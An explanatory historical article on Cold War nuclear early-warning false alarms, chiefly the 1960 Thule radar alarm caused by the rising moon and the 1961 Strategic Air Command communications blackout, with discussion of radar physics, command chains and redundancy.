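# False alarms in nuclear early warning, from the 1960 moonrise to the 1995 Norwegian rocket

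## What were early-warning systems built to do, and how can they be wrong?

An early-warning system is the network of radars, satellites, computers and communication lines that a state uses to detect a missile attack before the missiles land. During the Cold War only the United States and the Soviet Union had one. Both systems also produced false alarms, which are reports or indications of an attack when none is under way. Between 1960 and 1995 the causes included the rising moon, a failed relay station, a solar storm and a Norwegian research rocket. None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch. How close any of them came is still disputed, and depends a good deal on what the systems were for and who could do what after an alarm.

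In the early 1950s American planners worried mainly about bombers, which are slow. The United States and Canada agreed to build a chain of radars across the Arctic edge of the continent, the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, which entered service in 1957. Planners wanted at least two hours' notice, even of supersonic bombers, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues.

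Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) removed most of that margin. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, planners estimated that a missile would take 33 to 46 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon, so the planners expected only 15 to 37 minutes of warning and treated 15 as the minimum. However, a missile coasts along a fixed arc once its engines stop, so a computer can use a few accurate position readings to predict where it will land to within about 300 miles.

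Fifteen minutes' warning was useful mainly for getting bombers off the ground. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles from Omaha, Nebraska, could not bury or hide its bombers, so they would survive a missile attack only if they had already taken off. Ray says the warning radars also served as a deterrent, because Soviet planners who expected the bombers to escape would see less to gain from a surprise attack.

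Warning remained valuable through the 1960s, although some officials had expected it to matter less once the United States had enough missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack. Bombers still needed warning to take off in time, and Wainstein and colleagues count 945 of them among the 2,650 major American strategic delivery systems of 1968. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also kept arguing that national leaders needed the minutes of warning to make any decision.

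### The American radars and the people they reported to

The Air Force proposed three northern radar stations in June 1955 but shelved the idea when the estimate came to about $1.3 billion. Within weeks of the Soviet Union orbiting Sputnik in October 1957, the project was revived as the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS. The new requirement was unrealistically ambitious, calling for 100 per cent reliability in all weathers and the rejection of false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

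Thule, in north-west Greenland, reached what the Air Force called initial operational capability on 1 October 1960. Clear, in Alaska, followed on 30 September 1961 and Fylingdales, in England, in September 1963. These are Ray's dates. Wainstein and colleagues put the first two in September 1960 and June 1961, perhaps because "operational" could mean several things while contractors were still testing. The three sites together cost roughly $900 million and covered only the northern approaches, so a missile from a submarine, or an ICBM on an unusually long or low path, could go round them. All three places still had warning radars in 2011, the date of the military instruction that Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

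A warning from Thule began with a radar echo, from which a computer at the site estimated an object's path. The result then went to the Colorado Springs headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The two main routes were a submarine cable to Newfoundland, with land links beyond it, and a chain of radio stations through Baffin Island and Labrador that bounced signals off the lower atmosphere. The radio route did not become fully operational until 15 September 1961, so for most of its first year Thule depended on the cable, with some back-up links for emergencies. Communications could easily be the weak part of a warning system. As much as 98 per cent of the DEW Line's traffic had at times reached NORAD garbled.

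NORAD's screens showed calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact, the status of each radar site and any signs of jamming. They also showed the alarm level, a graded figure for how threatening the radar data looked. Nearly all of this went simultaneously to SAC in Omaha and to three rooms in the Pentagon, those of the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Air Force. SAC could therefore see a warning without waiting for a telephone call from NORAD in Colorado.

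People further along the chain could order more. Crews at a radar site could only report. NORAD assessed the data, decided the alarm level and could have fighters scrambled. SAC could bring its crews to readiness and, under rules the Air Force introduced in 1958, send its alert bombers into the air. The order to attack was the president's to give. Air Force Magazine (1961) described the alert force as ready to carry out its mission "upon orders from the President".

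It is not entirely clear who could launch the bombers. In 1958 the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* informed the Joint Chiefs that the chief of staff had instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force "automatically" in a defense emergency. But the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, says that "national authorities" could order the launch under Positive Control, a system President Eisenhower approved the same year. These may be two stages of one rule, or SAC's commander may have had more freedom in practice than the Archive's description suggests.

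### What an alert set in motion

Strategic Air Command began keeping bombers on permanent ground alert on 1 October 1957. The command's own history, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), describes aircraft at the ends of runways with bombs loaded and crews close by, ready to take off within 15 minutes. Eleven per cent of the bombers and tankers were on alert in the first year, a third in 1960 and half from July 1961.

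When an alarm came, the crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, then either waited for more information or took off. They could launch faster if the force was already at a higher state of readiness. Wainstein and colleagues report that up to 14 per cent of the alert aircraft could launch within eight minutes from SAC's normal posture in the early 1960s. At DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of American military readiness, up to 43 per cent could. The entire alert force could take off in as little as 11 minutes.

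Under the Air Force's "Fail Safe" procedure, bombers could take off without being committed to an attack. Crews flew to a set point on their route and turned for home unless they received a "go" word, so they needed no recall order. A broken radio link would therefore reduce the size of a SAC attack but would not start one. In the tests of early 1958, the word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft.

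Nothing like this existed for missiles. The chief of staff expected the coming warning radars to pick up false targets, and he wrote that in such a case the Air Force would not want to launch missiles, which "could not be turned back". Warning could shorten a missile's countdown, and that was all it could safely do. (Launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles on the strength of sensor reports alone, gives up this caution, and a later section deals with it.)

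He also claimed that launching the bombers under "Fail Safe" did not carry "the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. That seems too strong. The bombers' orders would prevent a mistaken attack if every crew followed them, but a bomber could still crash with nuclear weapons on board, and Soviet leaders might mistake a mass take-off for an attack.

### The Soviet system

The Soviet Union started later and at first had a narrower purpose. It began building its first two warning radars in 1963–64, at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula and at Skrunda in Latvia, and put them into service in August 1970. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, thinks their main job was probably to support Moscow's missile defences. A 1972 plan called for an integrated system in which satellites would detect the hot exhaust of missiles soon after launch and radars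 around the country's edge would pick up approaching warheads. By January 1979 the radar network had six sites.

The Soviet Union launched its first early-warning satellite in 1972, began limited operations in 1978, and placed the system on combat duty only in 1982. Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a self-destruct charge that fired if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Two much larger radars, at Pechora and Gabala, opened in 1984 and 1985, five years late. Most of the other radars in that programme were still unfinished when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

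The finished Soviet network had gaps. The first-generation satellites could detect launches from American territory but not from submarine patrol areas, and the radars left some approaches uncovered. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the Soviet military could accept these gaps because the system only had to detect a massive attack, which some of the radars were bound to pick up.

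The Soviet reporting chain had more links than the American one. According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a satellite alarm went from the control centre south-west of Moscow to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, though some alarms seem to have gone all the way up automatically. The General Staff's duty officer would then set up a conference call, believed to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. After that, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

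Soviet bombers did not stand on nuclear alert, so a false alarm in Moscow could set fewer forces in motion than one in Omaha. Podvig acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, and most of what he knows comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real attack. Designers cannot simply reduce both kinds of error at once.

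Suppose a computer scores every radar echo from 0 to 100 by how much it resembles a missile, and sounds an alarm whenever a score passes a threshold. The numbers below are invented.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per year | Chance of missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 20% |
| 70 | 10 | 5% |
| 60 | 100 | 1% |

A real attack may produce weak or odd echoes. Lowering the threshold catches more of these, but it also causes more false alarms from satellites, meteors and electrical noise, because some of them score as high as the weak echoes. Changing the threshold only selects a different row of the table. To reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, engineers need a better sensor, or a second one that works by different physics (the idea behind dual phenomenology, discussed later).

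Attacks are also very rare, which affects how far an alarm can be trusted more than people tend to expect. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 per year and the threshold is set at 80, the system will give about 100 false alarms in a century and, on average, 0.8 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. An officer who assumes that every alarm is false will almost always be right, but he will also dismiss the warning of a real attack, which the system exists to provide.

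The Air Force had already seen something like this on the DEW Line. In a trial between May and September 1958, SAC aircraft flew into the warning zone 73 times, and the main search radars detected every flight. The radars' automatic alarms went off about 9,750 times, and the evaluators judged only 14 per cent of these genuine. A second type of radar, which covered low altitudes, sometimes gave as many as four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. False alarms can then cause missed attacks, because operators stop paying attention to the warnings.

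Fifty years of engineering did not remove the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false reports. In the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role, treats this balance as adjustable but adds that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, but they want almost no false reports of an attack on the United States itself.

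### Four ways to get a false alarm

Thresholds don't explain every alarm in this history, because some of them began without any echo to score.

On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army's command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. According to the Arms Control Association, NORAD had a similar failure in 1979, when software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system. Test data is hard to recognise from the screen alone because it is designed to look like an attack, so the remedy is to ask the radar crews what they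 are actually detecting.

Early-warning systems can also mislead when they stop sending data. A dead line from Greenland might mean that a cable has broken or that Thule has been destroyed. Wainstein and colleagues note that commanders could treat a BMEWS blackout, or an attack on the system, as a possible sign of a wider attack. This rule is reasonable because it leaves an enemy who wants surprise with little to gain by blinding the radars first. But it also makes ordinary breakdowns, which are common, look like the start of a war. Fishing trawlers cut BMEWS cables in the system's early years, and an ordinary communications failure caused the alert of November 1961.

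Interference can cause false missile reports or be mistaken for enemy jamming, which is the more dangerous error. At the BMEWS sites, electrical noise from passing vehicles and maintenance equipment caused false missile reports until the Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the equipment to shielded rooms. An enemy might well jam the radars just before an attack, so noise from a natural source, such as the sun in May 1967, can look like a hostile act even when no missile appears on any screen.

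In the remaining kind of error, the radar works as designed and detects a real object, but the computer or the crew misinterprets the echo. Engineers blamed clouds and ice floes for some of the DEW Line's false alarms. Satellites and their fragments caused false alarms at Thule and Clear until a modification in July 1961. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 fits this category less neatly, because it really was a large rocket and only its purpose was harmless. At BMEWS, these errors began with the moon on 5 October 1960, four days after Thule reached initial operational capability.

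## How did the rising moon set off the Thule radar in October 1960?

On 5 October 1960 the moon rose in front of the BMEWS radars at Thule, and NORAD's alarm level went to five, the highest in use at the time. The computer had not predicted any impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Ray's one-paragraph account, which gives little more detail than this, draws on Air Defense Command histories and a 1964 report by RCA, the contractor that built the system. Wainstein and colleagues give a similarly short account. They agree on the date and the lack of predicted impacts, and add that SAC also treated the alarm as false.

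Thule had been a warning station for less than a week, and only in a limited sense. Some 700 RCA employees ran the site, and they still had to calibrate and test much of the equipment. The official dates were 31 December 1960 for manual operation and 30 January 1961 for automatic operation (31 January in NORAD's own history).

According to Ray, the data links between Thule and the NORAD display were not complete until December 1960, so people at Thule probably relayed the October alarm themselves. When the Alaskan site reached the same early stage in 1961, its staff read warnings off the computer and passed them on by voice or teletype, and someone at NORAD entered them into the display by hand. The popular image of missile tracks streaming across NORAD's screens is therefore probably wrong.

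### Two beams and no tracker

Thule had four fixed search antennas, each 400 feet wide and 165 feet high. A switching system swept a narrow radio beam from side to side every few seconds. Each antenna covered 40 degrees of the horizon and produced two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizontal and the other at 7 degrees. Their estimated range was 2,500 nautical miles, or about 4,630 kilometres.

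The computer needed both beams to work out where a missile was going. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960), published two months before the alarm, explains that a missile's echo gives one position and velocity as it passes through the lower beam and a second set "seconds later" as it passes through the upper beam. From these the computer calculates the missile's path, and from the path the launch point and the place and time of impact.

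At a distance of 2,000 kilometres, the two radar beams are about 120 kilometres apart, so a missile rising at 2 kilometres a second would take a minute, rather than seconds, to cross them. An object that takes much longer is unlikely to be a missile.

The original design also included tracking radars, steerable dishes that could lock on to a single object, partly to reduce false alarms. The Air Force left them out of Thule's first stage to stay within a budget of $822.7 million, and it also cut the search radars from three beams to two. In August 1960 it approved one tracker for Thule, but construction lasted from October 1960 until July 1961. On the night of the alarm, Thule could therefore detect an object but could not follow it. A tracker would probably have shown within minutes that the object was moving with the rest of the sky.

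### An echo from 384,400 kilometres away

The radar could detect the moon, far beyond its range of 4,630 kilometres, because that figure applies to small targets. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so at the moon's distance, 83 times the radar's range, an echo is about 47 million times weaker than it would be at the limit of that range. But the moon is a disc of some 9.5 trillion square metres and reflects about 7 per cent of the radar energy that hits it. Its echo is therefore roughly ten thousand times stronger than that of a one-square-metre target at the limit of the radar's range.

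The computer then got the distance wrong. A radar finds distance by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. Thule's search radars sent about 27 pulses a second, or one every 37 milliseconds. In that time a radio signal can travel to an object 5,552 kilometres away and back. That distance is almost exactly 3,000 nautical miles, the maximum range that Electronics World gives. The echo of anything closer arrives before the next pulse leaves, so the radar can tell which pulse it belongs to.

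An echo from the moon takes about 2.56 seconds, by which time the radar has sent another 69 pulses. If the computer matches the echo to the most recent pulse, it leaves out 69 whole intervals:

384,400 km − (69 × 5,551.7 km) ≈ 1,330 km

The exact figure matters little, because with this timing every echo appears to come from between zero and 5,552 kilometres away. The moon's distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometres over a month, so its apparent range could fall anywhere in that interval. An object 1,330 kilometres away and 3.5 degrees above the horizontal would be about 220 kilometres up, a reasonable height for a missile.

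The moon was approaching Thule far more slowly than a missile would. The Earth's rotation carries Thule towards a rising moon at only about 100 metres a second, which shifts the frequency of the echo by some 300 hertz. A missile approaching at 5 kilometres a second would shift it by about 14,000 hertz. In his memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a technician who worked on Thule's tracking radar, recalls that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts did not fit the computer's model of a real threat. He probably heard this from colleagues, since the tracker wasn't finished until the following summer, but his account is consistent with the physics. It would also explain why the computer predicted no impacts, since it could not fit the echoes to a missile's path.

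Neither official history explains how the system arrived at an alarm level of five. But Ray calls some later false reports "single-fan threats", so the system could evidently class something as a threat after detecting it in only one beam, before it could calculate a path. The alarm level may have depended mainly on how many detections came in.

If a beam is about one degree thick, the moon takes some 25 minutes to pass through it, and at one sweep every five seconds the radar would have detected it about 300 times. These repeated detections may be why accounts differ so widely about how many missiles appeared to be coming. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper report on a later alarm, mentions a single ICBM. A television re-creation reviewed in Time's *Television Actuals* had more than a hundred objects, and McManus describes thousands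 of warnings.

### The 20-minute gap

Ray writes that the moon entered the lower beam first and the upper beam 20 minutes later, but the moon can't climb that fast at Thule.

The moon moves across the sky at about 14.5 degrees an hour, but near the pole it rises at a shallow angle to the horizon. Thule's radar site was 927 miles from the North Pole, at about 76.6 degrees north. The moon's fastest climb there is 14.5 × cos 76.6°, or 3.4 degrees an hour, though its northward motion that week might have raised this to 3.5. The moon therefore needed about an hour to get from one beam to the other.

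None of the possible explanations for the discrepancy is very satisfying. The beams had some thickness, and the moon's echo was strong enough to register at their edges, so less than an hour could have passed between the last report from the lower beam and the first from the upper one. But Ray seems to mean the time between the first report from each beam, and thickness doesn't shorten that if both beams are equally thick. Someone may also have calculated the figure afterwards for the wrong place. Twenty minutes is about right for a moon rising at the latitude of New Jersey, where RCA managed the project, though this could easily be a coincidence.

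Wainstein and colleagues write that the echoes appeared in "one of the Thule fans". This contradicts Ray if "fan" means one of the two beams, but may not if it means one of the four sectors that the antennas covered.

So we can't infer from the 20 minutes how long anyone at NORAD worried. The upper beam probably couldn't have helped them much either. BMEWS was supposed to give between 15 and 37 minutes' warning, so after an hour a real attack would have been over, and even after 20 minutes the first warheads might have landed. NORAD's staff presumably either decided the alarm was false while the moon was still in the lower beam or noticed that nothing had exploded.

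### What persuaded NORAD?

Both official histories cite the missing impact predictions, as does the television version. In Time's summary, the computers showed no point of origin or impact, and as the minutes passed, NORAD's commander decided that this was not an attack.

A better-known story credits Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander. In this account, Slemon was in charge that day and asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. When he heard that Khrushchev was in New York, he concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be attacking the United States.

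Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, printed the story only 13 months after the alarm, in an English-language article against bomb shelters taken from *The Nation*. The story's central fact is also correct, since Khrushchev was attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York from 19 September to 13 October 1960. However, the passage gives no source for the conversation, and the story supported its author's argument. He was arguing that shelters make war more likely, and that an attack would have seemed more credible if Khrushchev had been in one. The two official histories and Time's review don't mention Slemon or Khrushchev.

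The 1961 article calls Khrushchev's whereabouts "one reason" the United States did not retaliate. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling by Today I Found Out, makes them the reason Slemon called off the alert. The earlier version is easier to believe. An officer who already had a strange alarm with no impact points might well have asked where Khrushchev was and been reassured to hear he was in New York. That could not have settled the matter, because it was evidence only against a deliberate attack, not against an accidental or unauthorised launch.

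It is less clear how far the alarm spread. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, who had run the project for RCA, describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on their runways. In its account, Holmes is roused from bed in New Jersey, hears the signals described over the telephone and realises that they must be coming from the moon. The detail about the bed is probably wrong. The moon had been full the day before, and a nearly full moon rises at around sunset. Sunset at Thule came in mid-afternoon Colorado time, when it was about six in the evening in New Jersey.

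According to the newspaper report that mentions one ICBM, SAC responded "quickly" but stopped well short of war. This could mean that crews ran to their bombers, which was routine, or only that officers picked up their telephones. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others something close to panic, though it also repeats the popular claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The official histories describe a calm response. Their writers worked for the military, which had reason to prefer that version, but the studies were classified, so there was no need to reassure the public. They are probably more accurate than a magazine profile that presents someone as a hero.

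### Why the requirements did not prevent it

The Air Force had asked for protection against meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but a filter for those would not have removed the moon's echo. A meteor trail gives a brief echo, and the northern lights tend to give a spread-out, shifting one. The moon's echo is strong and steady and comes from one direction.

The engineers may also have assumed that they could ignore anything well beyond 3,000 nautical miles because it was out of range. McManus thinks they had not considered that the beams would reach the moon and return. If so, they overlooked a known effect, since US Army engineers had received radar echoes from the moon as early as January 1946.

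Testing could have revealed the problem, and it isn't clear why it didn't. Thule's radars were already transmitting in August 1960, and the moon must have risen through their beams on several days each month that summer. Perhaps the engineers noticed strong echoes but did not connect them with the warning computer, or perhaps the computer wasn't yet processing the data. The first days of official operation didn't reveal the problem either, because on 1 October the moon was so far south that it barely reached Thule's horizon, and it would not climb through both beams on the side the radars faced for several more days.

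### Blocking the moon

Ray says only that a permanent fix kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. Wainstein and colleagues call the fix "improved gating". Gating means accepting only signals that meet some condition, such as arriving within a set time. Wright says the fix took a few weeks.

McManus describes the device, which the technicians called a "Moon Gater". They switched it on when a moonrise was due in one of the radar's sectors, and it changed the receivers' frequency every 1.5 seconds. He doesn't mention the transmitters, but they presumably changed frequency as well. A missile's echo comes back within 37 milliseconds, almost always before the next change, but the moon's takes 2.56 seconds, and by then the receiver is on another frequency and doesn't pick it up.

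This solution is neat because it uses the true delay of the moon's echo, the one property the computer had been discarding. The memoir may leave out some details, though. If the radar had merely alternated between two frequencies every 1.5 seconds, about 70 per cent of the moon's echoes would have arrived after it had switched back to the original frequency. With three frequencies in rotation, none would have got through.

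The fix probably made the radar a little less sensitive whenever the moon was in view. McManus remembers that the receivers ran slightly out of tune while the gater was on, so lights in the control room turned from green to yellow, the colour for marginal performance.

### Vehicles, test equipment and satellites

Electrical noise from vehicles and test equipment at the site caused the next false alarms. They appeared in only one beam, and Ray says they did not lead NORAD to take any undue action. Noise from a truck doesn't move from the lower beam to the upper one at the speed of a missile, so the second beam was a fairly good check against this kind of false alarm.

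That check failed with satellites. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second, and a long-range missile at about 7 when its engines stop. Both coast across the two beams in quick succession, so the computer can fit a path to either. Satellite alarms therefore showed up in both beams at Thule and at Clear, where the radars had begun working in early 1961.

Radar can distinguish a missile from a satellite because the missile's path meets the ground, but their speeds are close enough that a modest measurement error could cause one to be mistaken for the other. Another way to tell them apart is to keep a list of known satellites and predict when each will pass. NORAD took operational control of the American space-tracking network in November 1960, and in June 1961 the network's cataloguing centre moved from Massachusetts to NORAD's base in Colorado. Ray does not say which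 of the two methods engineers used in the July modification that ended the satellite alarms. A list would have needed constant updating, because it would not have included newly launched satellites or fragments of ones that had just broken up.

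## Why did a communications failure look like an attack in November 1961?

On 24 November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost contact with both BMEWS radars and with NORAD for about four minutes, and its commander ordered the alert bombers to their runways. This was the next serious false alarm after the satellites, and it involved no radar echo.

Most of what is known about those minutes comes from *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a front-page story in the Washington Star of 1 April 1962. The CIA kept a clipping and released it in 1998. Fryklund places the alarm "late last fall", at the height of the Berlin crisis, and later writers give the exact date.

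### Four minutes in Omaha

At about 5 a.m., lights on a board in SAC's underground command post indicated that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. The officers on duty told General Thomas Power, SAC's commander. They also tried to call Air Defense Command's headquarters in Colorado Springs, where NORAD had its operations centre, but the lines were dead.

Without waiting for an explanation, Power picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and ordered the alert bombers to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off. Crews ran to aircraft already loaded with hydrogen bombs. In Omaha, officers began preparing for war while looking for a fault in their own equipment.

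The lines suddenly came back after slightly more than four minutes. SAC learned that the radars were undamaged and that nobody had attacked Colorado Springs, but it let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, the whole alert force, half of SAC's bombers, was waiting to take off. Power then sent it back to routine alert.

The four minutes in the headline are how long the blackout lasted. Bomber crews continued their preparations for at least eight minutes after SAC knew there was no attack.

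The timing also explains why Power acted so fast. If he had waited four minutes to see whether the lines recovered, his bombers would have been ready after 16.5 minutes, too late if an attack came with only the minimum 15 minutes' warning.

### Why silence looked like an attack

SAC's officers could explain the silence as a Soviet attack or a communications failure, and neither seemed likely. American intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations for a strike, and it believed the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States and guarantee its own destruction. But SAC had duplicate circuits, and in some cases more than two, so in theory it could not lose contact with BMEWS and Colorado Springs at the same time. An enemy planning a massive attack might well start by destroying the radars.

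SAC may have had another reason to be suspicious. In May 1961 a group calling itself the American Republican Army had dynamited three microwave relay towers in the western United States. According to Chiles's list of Cold War alerts, *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), the bombings interrupted SAC's alert network and briefly raised fears that the Soviets were sabotaging it before an attack. Chiles thinks the memory may have added to SAC's worries in November, which is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

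The case for an attack depended on the duplicate lines, and some invented numbers show how much. Suppose four lines connect the radars with Omaha, and each is out of order for a thousandth of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If the lines fail independently, the chance that all four are down at a given moment is:

(1/1,000)⁴ = 1 in 1,000,000,000,000

By coincidence, all four lines would be dead at once for about three-thousandths of a second per century, so an officer who finds them all dead can practically rule it out. Even if he expects a Soviet attack only once in a thousand years, an attack is a far better explanation than coincidence.

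Now suppose that all four lines pass through one relay station, which breaks down for a few minutes once every ten years. The station is much more reliable than any single line, but in a thousand years it will cause a hundred total silences, against one caused by an attack. The officer should therefore be almost sure that the silence is harmless. Adding more lines through the relay would make no difference, because it would still fail just as often.

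The multiplication is valid only if the lines fail independently. (The same assumption can break down when a single cause misleads two kinds of sensor, as a later section explains.) Even a little doubt about this changes the answer. If the officer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his lines share such a relay, he should expect a harmless silence about once in a thousand years. That is as often as he expects an attack, so a silence is equally likely to mean either.

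SAC's officers therefore reasoned quite well from what they believed about their lines. What they believed was wrong.

### Where the lines met

The BMEWS lines ran far apart for most of their length. Ray traces two routes from each radar site. Thule's cable route passed through New York, Georgia and Texas, and its radio route passed through Labrador. From Clear, in Alaska, one route followed the Alaska Highway and crossed Montana, while the other used a submarine cable to Washington state and then telephone circuits through California.

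All four ended at Colorado Springs, and NORAD sent the data on to Omaha from there. In 1958 SAC had supported the radar project on condition that its command post would be a primary recipient of attack data, but it still depended on Colorado Springs for that data.

A break near Colorado Springs could therefore cut Omaha off from both radars and from NORAD. The lights on the board and the dead telephone lines were probably two effects of one fault, but in the command post they must have looked like separate pieces of evidence, each making the other more alarming.

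Fryklund was told much the same. The lines that were meant to back each other up "all ran together at one point", and the trouble occurred there. He writes that this was apparently a design mistake and that the lines had since been separated. The Pentagon would not disclose the exact cause because it feared the details might help an enemy.

Later writers disagree about what failed. A chronology of nuclear mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Chiles blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs, but cites no document. *Threatening Coincidence*, a short account from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, mentions an AT&T switch.

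These versions may not all conflict, since a technician could have caused the trouble by throwing a switch. The four-minute recovery fits that kind of error slightly better than an overheated motor, which would need time to cool unless the station had a spare. But this is weak evidence, and the official record doesn't settle the question either. Ray's history describes the false alarms of 1960 and 1961 in some detail but omits this one, perhaps because the radars weren't involved.

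The evidence for a shared point in Colorado is much stronger than the evidence for what caused the breakdown there. Fryklund reported the shared point within months, and all three later accounts are consistent with it. Almost any fault that stopped the relay would have had the same effect in Omaha.

### Did a bomber confirm that Thule was still there?

SAC could also try to reach Greenland by radio. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC contacted a B-52 flying near Thule on airborne alert, the practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. The crew radioed the BMEWS station and reported that no attack had taken place. Chiles says only that SAC learned this by short-wave radio.

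Fryklund mentions neither the bomber nor the short-wave radio, and says the tension eased when the ordinary lines came back. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung claims that only the bomber's contact with the radar station averted a response. This is hard to believe, because the blackout ended by itself after four minutes and Power had only told his bombers to get ready. Several more decisions would have been needed before any attack. Both Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation also say that SAC lost contact with three BMEWS sites, but the third, Fylingdales, had not yet opened.

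A bomber may well have been in the area, but it is less clear that SAC had sent it to watch the radars. SAC did run such a patrol, called Hard Head. The Nuclear Information Project describes a nuclear-armed aircraft circling continuously above Thule to keep the base and its radar in sight. doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, dates the first flights to 1961, but the archive file described in University of Toronto Libraries' *Hard Head (19620126-19650128)* (1962) starts on 26 January 1962, two months after the blackout.

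That file concerns flights through Canadian airspace, so the patrol could be older than the paperwork. Alternatively, SAC may have set up the patrol because of the blackout, and later writers may have wrongly assumed it was already in place. In that case, any bomber near Thule in November was on an ordinary alert flight, which SAC had been flying in some form since 1958.

### The 1968 crash

The patrol was a sensible way to deal with dead telephone lines, because the crew could see whether the radars were still standing and report by a radio that did not depend on a relay station in Colorado. But SAC was flying a bomber carrying nuclear weapons above the site, and it could crash there.

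On 21 January 1968, a B-52 from Plattsburgh, New York, carrying four thermonuclear bombs, crashed on the sea ice near Thule, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”* says that the plane had been secretly monitoring the BMEWS site. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the area, but there was no nuclear explosion.

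If the bomber had crashed into the radar station, SAC could have lost its link to the radars and its observer at the same time. It would then have had to rely on the Bomb Alarm System, a network of sensors around likely targets that reported the flash of a nuclear explosion. The table compares what SAC might have learned in four situations.

| Event | Lines from Thule | Patrol bomber | Bomb Alarm System |
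|---|---|---|---|
| Relay failure far from Thule | Dead | Reports radars intact | No explosion |
| Soviet nuclear attack on Thule | Dead | Reports destruction, or silent | Explosion |
| Bomber crashes into the station | Dead | Silent | No explosion, or a fault |
| Bomber crashes into the station and a bomb detonates | Dead | Silent | Explosion |

From Omaha, the last case could look exactly like an attack, but it was very unlikely because designers had tried to ensure that an accident would not set off a nuclear explosion. The third case needed only a crash in the wrong place, and it would have left SAC with two of its three sources silent and the other perhaps out of order.

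The sensors were not fully separate from the other links either. Wentworth, a contributor to a website on Cold War communications, relays the memories of a late friend who worked in the building where the submarine cable came ashore at Thule. The Bomb Alarm wiring ran through the same building. In this account, the crash narrowly missed the building but damaged the alarm cable, which sent a false report of a detonation and led SAC to think someone had bombed Thule. If true, the story would confirm the flaw, but it is second-hand and undocumented, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

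*The Limits of Safety* (1993), political scientist Scott Sagan's study of nuclear accidents, treats the crash as a central case and gives it a chapter called "Redundancy and Reliability". Redundancy means having spare parts or back-up systems in case one fails. The patrol was such a back-up, but it could also destroy the system it was there to support.

The patrol may still have prevented more confusion than it risked, because a crew could report that the radar station was intact whenever a line failed, and a crash on the station itself would have been rare. But SAC evidently did not think keeping armed bombers in the air was worth the risk of another accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* says that the United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash.

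### Did the layers of checks work?

The Pentagon kept the 1961 alarm secret for four months, partly because it feared that people would mistakenly think the country had gone to the brink of war over an error. When the story came out, officials argued that it showed the opposite. They told Fryklund that Power had used his judgement and moved his forces into position without sending them to fight. If he had launched the bombers under the "Fail Safe" procedure, SAC and the country's leaders would still have had at least two hours to look for other signs of an attack before the president decided whether to send the "go" signal. The officials believed that any one of these checks would have been enough.

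SAC was rather proud of the episode. Some of its officers had doubted that half the bombers could be ready within 15 minutes, but in this unplanned test before dawn, that many were ready in 12 and a half.

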